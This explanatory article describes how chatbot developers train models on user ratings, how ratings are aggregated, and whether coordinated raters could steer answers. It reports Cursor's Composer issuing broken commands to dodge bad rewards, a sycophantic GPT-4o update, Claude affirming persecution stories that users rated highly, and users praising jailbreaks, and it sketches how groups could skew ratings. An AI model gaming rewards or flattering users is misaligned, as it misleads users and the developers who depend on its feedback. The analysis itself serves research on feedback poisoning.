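# Can Mass Opinion or Organised Groups Steer AI Systems That Learn From User Feedback?

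## How a user's reaction changes a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let users react to an answer, usually with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Meta's chatbot also offers a heart, and OpenAI sometimes shows two answers side by side and asks which one the user prefers. Each recorded reaction is a *rating*. Companies use ratings to judge their products, and some also use them to train the next version of the model. The older training method uses paid annotators, who compare answers under written guidelines. Ordinary users have no guidelines and rate for their own reasons, so researchers call their reactions *user feedback* to distinguish them from annotators' judgements. Training on user feedback gives the public some influence over what a model tells all its users. It also raises the question of whether a widespread mistake, or a group that coordinates its ratings, can influence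 the model's answers in the same way.

Suppose a user asks which planet is the hottest, and the chatbot answers Mercury, because it is closest to the Sun. The hottest planet is actually Venus, because its thick atmosphere traps heat. But the user has always thought it was Mercury, is pleased to see this confirmed, and taps thumbs-up.

A user's reaction does not change the model immediately, and whether it ever does depends on what the company does with that reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public description of the steps, explaining how Meta trained versions of its Llama model on the heart reactions that users gave its chatbot.

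### From the tap to the next release

The model that named Mercury had already been through two kinds of training. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with a sentence that says a woman did not turn left but stops before saying where she turned instead. Early in training, the model completes it more or less at random. Later it supplies "right", "around" or "back". Training gradually adjusts the model's *weights*, the large set of numbers that determine its output. Most of what a model can state about planets comes from this stage.

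*Post-training* then turns the word predictor into an assistant. OpenAI describes the usual steps in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days because the model's answers had become too agreeable. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a set of reward signals grades them, and training makes high-graded answers more likely and low-graded ones less likely. Ratings can supply one of those signals. *Preference tuning* means any training that makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

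A user's reaction must first be recorded in a dataset. In Meta's version, each entry contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a 1 if the user left a heart or a 0 if not. A missing heart counts as 0 whatever the reason, so a correct answer about Venus that a thousand people read and closed adds a thousand zeros. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so Han and colleagues over-represented hearts until they made up 10% of a million training examples. This gives a single heart much more weight in the training data than in the traffic it came from.

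The company may then filter the feedback. Meta's researchers tried to screen out ratings that punished the chatbot for properly refusing a dangerous request. The screening helped only a little, so they dropped it, kept even the adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety score later in the process. They would not have filtered out a heart on the Mercury answer. Google might, because its reviewers check some answers for accuracy. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, they read a subset of chats, judge whether answers were inaccurate, and suggest better ones.

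Filtering out training examples can also teach a model something nobody intended. Cursor, an AI code editor company, used to discard examples in which its model Composer issued an invalid command. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer then began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never lead to a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

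The developers use the remaining examples to train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a conversation and an answer and predicts how well users will receive the answer. They build it so that they can score answers no user has seen. Meta's reward model predicts the probability that a user will react with a heart. A single tap among a million examples hardly changes the model's predictions, but many taps on answers with something in common do. The common feature may be a claim about Mercury, a cheerful tone, or agreement with whatever the user seemed to expect.

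Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to update the chatbot. Meta's model generated four answers to each prompt, and each update moved it towards the one with the best overall score. That score combined the heart score with scores for helpfulness and safety, which came from two other reward models trained on annotators' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the researchers compared runs in which the heart score had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. How much the Mercury tap affects the model depends a good deal on the heart score's weight, which the company chooses and the raters never see.

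Without a brake, this procedure would drag the model towards any strange text that happened to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with. In its standard form, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is calculated by dividing the new model's probability for each answer by the old model's, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results over the new model's answers. The number β sets how strongly training penalises the new model for moving away from the old one.

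Suppose, for simplicity, that the planet question has only two possible answers, Mercury and Venus. If the old model answered Mercury 40% of the time, raising that to 80% gives a divergence of about 0.33. If it answered Mercury once in a thousand times, raising that to 80% gives about 5.0, fifteen times as much. The penalty is therefore a weak guard against common mistakes, which the old model already repeats fairly often because they appear throughout its pre-training text. It is much stronger against an absurd claim that hardly anyone has written down, though a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

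Ratings count a second time when the new model is tested before its public release. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experts try the model by hand and checks for safety problems. It then gives the model to a small share of users and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with everyone else's. Han and colleagues propose holding back any model whose predicted rate of hearts drops, but only if this test is combined with checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety. The other checks matter because, on a test of hearts alone, a model that had learned to say Venus could do worse than one that kept telling people what they already thought.

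Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on users' ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested one of these, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), on a small open model. For each rated answer, KTO takes the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under a frozen copy of the original. Training raises this ratio after a thumbs-up and lowers it after a thumbs-down. KTO measures the change against the model's general drift, so an answer has to become more probable relative to the rest, and once it is well above them, further increases count for little. A setting, again written β, controls how soon this levelling off happens, and a high value keeps the new model close to the original. KTO raises the probability of the sentence about Mercury directly, without an intermediate model whose predictions the developers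 could inspect first.

### Ratings, training text and live search

People can also get their opinions into a chatbot's answers by posting them online, without rating any answers. OpenAI says it may train on public forums, blogs and posts after filtering out material such as hate speech, adult content and spam. If many people post that Mercury is the hottest planet, the phrase appears more often in the text from which the model learns to predict words. Users' conversations with the chatbot can also become training text.

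Online posts can also affect a chatbot's answers without training the model or changing its weights. Many chatbots search the web or a social network while composing an answer, and Google notes that some Gemini responses draw on Search results. A post found this way can change the chatbot's answer within minutes of going up. The effect ends when the post is removed or the search stops returning it.

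These routes call for different defences. A company that discards suspicious ratings can still have a chatbot that quotes posts a crowd wrote that morning. It is also hard for outsiders to tell which route caused an incident. A chatbot that repeats a fringe belief may have picked it up from ratings, training text or a search result, and its answer often looks the same in each case. Only the ratings route uses approval itself as a training signal, so it bears most directly on whether users can make a model repeat a claim by rating it highly.

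A single rating can feed two of these routes. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a thumbs up or thumbs down may send the entire conversation to training along with the rating. If someone argues for Mercury over ten messages and then gives the chatbot a thumbs up for agreeing, both the rating and the user's arguments may go to training.

### Retraining in batches

A chatbot can change its responses to one user without any change to the weights that serve everyone else. The model processes the earlier messages of the same chat each time it answers, and some products also keep notes about a user from one chat to the next, a feature called memory. People who say that chatbots learn from every conversation have usually noticed one of these effects.

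Ratings change a model in batches. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after May 2024. Coding tools are updated much faster. Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a simplified version of its reward scheme: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is above zero exactly when p exceeds 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is lower than that. Cursor took between an hour and a half and two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

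For Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks, the cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, converts reactions such as a dissatisfied follow-up message into rewards, adjusts the weights, and runs a set of tests before release. This is still retraining, since each version is fixed while people use it. A group trying to influence ChatGPT through ratings may wait months for the next update and then have trouble telling its own effect from other changes. With a five-hour cycle, it could try something in the morning and look for results in the evening, and staff would have little time to notice an odd pattern in the data.

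### What the companies state

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained the GPT-4o update, which it released and then withdrew, with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It did not say in its account of the update whether it kept that signal after the withdrawal. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations and Codex programming tasks unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out rates a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on that conversation. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, but customers of its programming interface can opt in, for instance by leaving feedback in its test environment.

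Anthropic made a similar exception in 2024, when its general rule was the reverse. It did not train on customers' chats by default, but a user could give permission by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024). Individual users now choose whether to let the company train on their chats and coding sessions. Whatever they choose, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years if they click a thumb, and may train models on it. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) includes the same possibility for Claude Opus 5. Both documents say only that the company "may" train on these conversations, and the consumer page does not specify whether the thumb serves as a reward or the conversation is used only as training text.

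Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects the rater's privacy but makes manipulation harder to detect. After the separation, the company can't check whether two hundred ratings came from one account unless it has kept some substitute for the ID. Google likewise disconnects reviewed feedback from the account and keeps it for up to three years. If Gemini users switch off the Keep Activity setting, Google does not train its AI models on their future chats. If they still send feedback, Google collects it with context that can include the last 24 hours of their chats, and may use it to develop its machine-learning technology. That wording could cover training a reward model but does not confirm it. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* rules out training on Workspace customers' material in Gemini Notebook, even when they give a thumbs-up or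 thumbs-down.

Meta's paper is more informative than any of these policies because it gives the weights, the size of the dataset and the reason Meta hardly filtered it. But it describes an experiment from 2025 and doesn't show what Meta does with hearts today. The policies of xAI, the maker of Grok, are the least informative. A superseded policy, xAI (2024), allowed the company to collect thumbs ratings even from users who had opted out of training. The later policy, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an annual index of how much AI developers disclose, lets xAI use ratings to "develop and improve" its service. The Stanford assessors gave it no credit because it did not directly state which usage data xAI had used to build Grok 3.

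xAI is not unusual in this. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found the average down from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40, with training data and usage data among the most opaque subjects. For anyone trying to work out how many false ratings it would take to shift a commercial model, the missing figures are the ones that matter: how many ratings enter a training run, what share the filters remove, and how much weight the rest carry. OpenAI submitted its own report to the index. Where the form asked which usage data had gone into building its o3 model, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records the answer as "Not disclosed".

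## Who gives ratings and what a rating tells

A model trained on user feedback learns from the small share of its users who rate its answers. Only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. Han and colleagues found that the hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often left one when ending a conversation warmly.

Programmers rate more often, though still rarely. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google, using a random sample of 372 people who had made more than ten requests. They rated about 200 of their roughly 36,000 turns of conversation, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 people rated anything, and at least about two-thirds of the sample rated nothing. Nam and colleagues think programmers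 have little reason to interrupt their work to give ratings.

### The weight of a frequent rater

When ratings are this rare, anyone who rates often has a lot of influence. Suppose Anna and Ben each receive 1,000 answers from Meta's chatbot. Ben leaves one heart, which is average, while Anna hearts every answer. If the company counts every heart equally, Anna supplies as many examples of approval as 1,000 users like Ben. On a service with a million users like Ben and a thousand like Anna, half the hearts would come from users like Anna, who make up about 0.1% of the total. At the coding assistant's average rate, Anna would leave about 180 times as many ratings as Ben.

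Meta over-represented hearts in the training data, which does not change this ratio because it multiplies Anna's and Ben's hearts by the same factor. A cap on ratings per account would reduce the ratio.

But Anna's hearts give her little control over any particular answer. Because she hearts every answer, her ratings don't show which of two answers to the same question she prefers. They mostly teach the reward model that conversations like hers earn hearts. She would have more influence over what the chatbot says about planets if she hearted only the answers that named Mercury.

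It is hard to know in advance whether people who rate are happier or unhappier than those who don't. A heart can only record approval. But when Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the mood of programmers' follow-up messages, it classed about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate a chatbot's quality from a few ratings, assumes that dissatisfied users rate more often than satisfied ones.

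Its remedy is to weight each topic by its share of conversations rather than its share of ratings. Suppose companionship makes up 10% of a chatbot's conversations but 80% of its ratings, and homework makes up the rest. If 90% of the companionship ratings and 60% of the homework ratings are positive, the raw approval rate is 84%. Weighting by conversations lowers it to 63%. This corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but it works only if, within a topic, the decision to rate doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. If students are more likely to rate homework answers when they are pleased, the 60% is too high and reweighting topics won't fix it.

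### What one tap mixes together

The company receives the same 1 or 0 whatever the user's reason for the rating. The user who tapped thumbs-up on the Mercury answer may have thought it correct, liked its tone, or felt relieved to hear what they had hoped. Another user may tap thumbs-down on a sound answer out of annoyance at a refusal.

Meta's researchers read a sample of hearted messages and found that users were rewarding encouraging messages, friendly endings and factual answers they perceived as correct. A message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model trained on these hearts scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

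It can also be unclear which message a tap refers to. A heart at the end of a long chat may be for the last answer or for the whole conversation. Annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt, which makes the difference easy to see, while users rate single answers to prompts that nobody else wrote. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of annotators' comparisons, removed one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. The model lost only about 3% in accuracy, so the lack of pairs did little damage. But the labels came from annotators, and the test doesn't show what happens when raters judge something other than accuracy.

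Ratings contain information about satisfaction. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. A company that wants people to return therefore has good reason to collect these reactions. They don't establish whether the answers were true, because, as Nam and colleagues point out, a user can be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong.

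Explicit ratings are a crude measure even of satisfaction. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the ratings people gave chatbots with scores that software derived from interviews with the same people. People were much more lenient in their ratings than in the interviews, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the interview scores.

Approval can be higher in conversations that may be doing harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that risked distorting a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. In some, Claude had confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users had submitted with feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk had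 a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. The share of risky conversations in this feedback also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues could not rule out a change in who was giving ratings.

### Whether a model can learn from it

Users also react in words, by thanking the chatbot, complaining or repeating the question. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied these reactions in two public collections of chats. WildChat came from people who used OpenAI's models for free in exchange for sharing their conversations. LMSYS came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Liu and colleagues annotated 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

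Positive feedback did not always mean the answer was good. In each collection, 1,000 prompts that had led to positive feedback, gathered with the help of a language model, were slightly more toxic than random prompts. Some examples showed users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Many of the praised prompts in LMSYS were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to continue. Annoyance at refusals explained few of the complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses, and the share was about the same whether the user praised, complained or did neither.

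Training on these reactions gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues used KTO to train two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the praise and criticism. With the LMSYS chats, Vicuna's score on a benchmark of short questions stayed at 6.09, while Mistral's rose from 3.09 to 3.88. On a harder benchmark, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 and Mistral's hardly changed. Some of the noise probably came from the software that labelled the feedback. When Liu and colleagues checked it against their fully annotated conversations, only about a quarter of the messages labelled as praise were praise. A thumbs-up button avoids this problem but doesn't record the user's explanation.

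A stronger model then rewrote answers that users had criticised, either using the criticism or from scratch. A reward model preferred the version based on the criticism in only 48% of the LMSYS comparisons when it was given the criticism, and in 19% when it was not.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the fault lies with the automated judge. To be certain what was wrong with each answer, they had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors, such as reversing a cause and its effect, in good answers to 500 difficult questions. Gemini also wrote feedback explaining each error. It and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve the answers with and without the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real chats.

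| Answers to improve | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

They then took the cases where only the version written with feedback solved the problem, and used a stronger model to judge which version was better. For Gemini's revisions of real chats, the judge picked the correct version only 34% of the time. It tended to favour changes of style and miss the corrected error. Tests that rely on such judges, including the comparison by Liu and colleagues, can therefore make useful feedback look worthless.

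The case for detailed complaints is strong, but most ratings contain much less detail. In a smaller test, the feedback said only that the answer had a problem, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys. With this feedback, Gemini's success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points and Qwen's by 10.3, compared with 9.3 and 31.6 with a full explanation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left praise out of their tests, so the results don't measure the value of a thumbs-up.

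The results for real chats are also weaker because an answer counted as fixed if it did what the user had asked, even if the user was wrong. A chatbot that switched from Venus to Mercury after a complaint would have passed. The feedback on planted errors, by contrast, was written to be correct. Human annotators agreed closely with the automated check on planted errors but only slightly on real complaints. A model judged that just 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest was personal, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. The experiments also had models revise single answers without any training, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training.

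In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained two small Qwen models on reactions from simulated users. In most of the experiments, the smaller model attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts judged successful. When the shop's own score determined success, the model's test result rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it improved at first and then lost most of the gain.

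Kongsilp also built a separate model to judge each attempt from the user's reaction. One version treated politeness as approval, so an attempt could get the top score if the user thanked the assistant for trying but left with nothing. Three of five runs collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after training on one to three such failures on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they trained on were failures. They had learned from only about two examples a day, but Kongsilp did not establish whether this caused the decline.

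Interpreting people's reactions correctly doesn't help when they can't see the result. In a customer-service simulation, the customer had no access to the database that showed whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so mistaken thanks may not explain the whole decline. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could also be chance.

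Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with a higher share of failures among their training examples tended to have worse final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering). Part of this correlation is circular, as Kongsilp notes, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. These models also learned from only a handful of examples a night, so one mistake had far more influence than it would among Meta's million. However, users' limited knowledge is a constraint at any scale. A programmer can run code to see if it works, but someone who asks which planet is hottest has no similar way to test the answer.

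### Votes that other people can see

On many websites, people see how others have voted before they vote themselves. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), measured the effect of this on a news site where users vote on each other's comments. In a five-month study of 101,281 comments, they used false votes to raise the starting scores of some comments and lower those of others. They assigned the false votes at random, so any later difference had to come from the vote and not from the comment's quality.

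The next person to view a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had been given a false upvote, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. False downvotes attracted further downvotes, but other users gave enough upvotes to offset them, so there was no lasting effect. *Views you can use?* (Dizikes, 2013) reports that the upward effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports little evidence that high scores simply attracted people who like to upvote, and concludes that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

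Chatbot users usually rate answers in a private chat and see no count of earlier ratings, so a false rating can't sway the next person. A group that wants a thousand false ratings has to submit them all itself, whereas on a public site its first few votes might bring in others. However, honest users can't see the false ratings either, so they can't counter them with their own. The herding effect matters more where a company trains on public reactions, such as likes on a chatbot's posts, or picks its training text by forum score, because a high count may partly reflect who voted first.

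## How many ratings become one score

Users often disagree about an answer, but a reward model has to give it a single score. An *aggregation rule* combines many people's ratings into that score. Developers seldom choose this rule deliberately. It usually comes with the formula they use to fit the reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about these rules, using *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of voting.

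### From a split vote to a score

When ratings are choices between two answers, developers usually fit the reward model with the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each answer a score, or reward, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If a share p of raters prefers the first answer, the difference that fits best is

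reward of first answer − reward of second answer = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a chatbot shows many users two answers to the question about the hottest planet, and 60% choose Mercury over Venus. The difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. An even split gives 0, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2.

The formula makes sense if everyone is trying to judge the same thing and sometimes makes mistakes. Halpern and colleagues point out that it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. If every user is unsure and picks Mercury six times out of ten, the ratings are the same as if 60% of users were certain that it is Mercury and 40% were certain that it is Venus, so Mercury gets the same lead.

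### How training amplifies a majority

Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, while the penalty β holds it close to the model it started from. If training finds the best possible trade-off between the two, the result has a simple form:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

The odds are the probability that the model gives the first answer divided by the probability that it gives the second. The reward difference is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the multiplier equals p/(1 − p) raised to the power 1/β. For a 60/40 split, the multiplier is 1.5 to the power 1/β.

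Suppose the starting model was equally likely to output Mercury or Venus, so the old odds were 1. With β = 1, the new odds are 1.5, and the model outputs Mercury 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 0.1, the new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model outputs Mercury about 98% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other majorities.

| Raters who prefer Mercury | Reward difference | Says Mercury, β = 1 | Says Mercury, β = 0.5 | Says Mercury, β = 0.1 |
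|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

A modest majority can therefore produce nearly uniform output without anyone changing their mind. The 40% who chose Venus would almost never see their preferred answer. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing *preference collapse*.

The starting odds matter as well. Suppose only one in a thousand of the old model's answers was Mercury. With β = 0.1, a 60% majority raises that share to only about 5%, a two-thirds majority to about half, and a 75% majority to 98%. A fairly small increase in support can therefore remove the penalty's protection against rare claims.

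These figures assume plenty of ratings for both answers, a reward model that fits them exactly, training that continues until it reaches the optimum, and no reward other than user feedback. If users' choices had a weight of 0.3, the highest weight Meta tried for hearts, and the other scores rated both answers equally, the model with β = 0.1 would say Mercury 77% of the time instead of 98%. An accuracy score that favoured Venus could cancel the majority's lead.

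The exact numbers also depend on how the company converts ratings into rewards. Thumbs and hearts rate one answer at a time, so a company could use the approval rate as the score. If 60% of raters approved of the Mercury answer and 40% approved of the Venus answer, the scores would differ by 0.2, and the model would give the Mercury answer 88% of the time.

When several annotators compare the same two answers, many developers keep only the majority's choice, according to Halpern and colleagues. This amplifies the majority before training begins, because a 60/40 split is recorded as if it were unanimous. It is less of a concern with ordinary users, who rarely rate the same answers.

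### Borda count

A difference in scores can reproduce any split of raters between two answers, but with three or more answers, the scores often can't reproduce every split, and the reward model can only approximate them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when a Bradley–Terry model pools ratings affected by *hidden context*, it ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a measure used in voting. Hidden context is anything that affects a rating but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is or which standard they applied. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

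When the reward model fits the ratings as well as possible, its predicted average win rate for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

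Borda count can disagree with majority rule. Suppose the chatbot has three possible answers: Mercury, Venus with an explanation, and the single word "Venus". Of 100 raters, 60 rank Mercury first, the explained Venus second and the single word third. The other 40 rank the explained Venus first, the single word second and Mercury third.

| Answer | Preferred to Mercury | Preferred to explained Venus | Preferred to bare "Venus" | Borda count |
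|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explained Venus | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Bare "Venus" | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Mercury beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40, so it wins under majority rule. But the explained Venus answer has a higher Borda count, because everyone prefers it to the bare one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these ratings scores it about 0.31 above Mercury. If all three answers were equally likely at the start, training with β = 0.1 would produce the explained Venus answer about 95% of the time. Without the bare answer, training on the same raters' preferences would produce Mercury 98% of the time.

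In this case the extra answer helped the correct answer, but it could just as easily have hurt it. A bare "Mercury" that everyone ranked just below a fuller Mercury answer would have increased Mercury's lead. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the outcome can depend on which versions happened to be in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. To use it, developers have to judge how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

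Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. This gives some protection against a fringe claim with a devoted following if most raters reject it, but much less against a popular misconception that few people object to. Critics also complain that the method rewards bland answers.

The same votes can produce different winners under different voting rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C. Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and counts again, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which compares the options in pairs and discards the narrowest majority when the results contradict each other, puts B first.

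No rule avoids every problem of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can meet four reasonable requirements unless one person dictates the result. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings, always produce a consistent overall ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options using only how people rank those two. Borda count fails the last requirement, because adding the bare "Venus" reversed the order of Mercury and the explained Venus. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) discusses.

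### When everyone agrees and the score does not follow

Real reward models can't give each answer any score they like, because they score answers by the features they share with others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They tested it against two requirements:

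- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, the scores should follow it.

Ordinary Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency, as the planet example shows. Ge and colleagues proved that when the reward is a weighted sum, the Bradley–Terry method can violate both conditions, as can any method that minimises one of the usual convex loss functions.

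A reward model can give a lower score to an answer that every rater prefers. Suppose it scores answers on two features, confidence and detail. Most raters like both, while a minority dislikes confidence and doesn't care about detail. Two answers are nearly identical, except that one is slightly less confident and slightly more detailed. Everyone prefers that answer, the majority because it is more detailed and the minority because it is less confident. But the reward model has only one weight for each feature, and training sets these weights to fit all the other comparisons too. This can leave a large weight on confidence and hardly any on detail, so the model gives the answer everyone prefers the lower score.

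Ge and colleagues also looked for a rule that satisfies both requirements. In this setting, every rule that uses only the majority's preference in each pair violates Pareto optimality for some set of raters. Their solution ranks answers by how many others each one beats in majority votes, as far as the features allow, and never puts an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. Developers wouldn't need each rater's full ranking, only which answer the majority prefers in each pair and where raters are unanimous. They could estimate both from a sample.

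These results show that failures can happen but not how often they do. Ge and colleagues stress that their work is theoretical and was not meant to outperform existing methods. Halpern and colleagues report that later work found unanimity can also fail with more complex reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for weighted-sum rewards that violates the two requirements less often than the Bradley–Terry method does.

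Meeting these requirements would make a model more faithful to its raters, but not necessarily more accurate. In the planet example, pairwise majority consistency would put Mercury first, whereas Borda count put the correct answer first.

### Strength of feeling

A rating records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students. If the company trains on their choices, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves most users a small annoyance but deprives low-income users of information they may need to afford college.

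*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad this problem can get. In its model, each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer. Users tend to choose the answer that benefits them more, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. A number s sets how reliable they are. With s = 5, a user who gets a benefit of 1 from one answer and 0 from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

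Suppose that in the Pell Grant example, 20% of users have low incomes and get a benefit of 1 from an answer that mentions the grant and 0 from one that doesn't. The other 80% get 0 from the answer with the grant and 0.1 from the one without. With s = 5, low-income users almost always choose the answer with the grant, while the others choose the one without it only somewhat more often than not. Overall, users choose the two answers almost equally often, so the reward model gives them nearly equal scores. Yet the answer that mentions the grant has an average benefit of 0.20, two and a half times the other's 0.08.

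Gölz and colleagues define *distortion* as the average benefit of the best possible model divided by the average benefit of the trained one, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each user makes only one comparison, they proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

With s = 5 this is about 2.5, however many users take part. The bound comes from populations like the one above, where the ratings don't contain the information a better method would need. For Borda count, the paper proves only a weaker guarantee, the square of this figure, or about 6.4.

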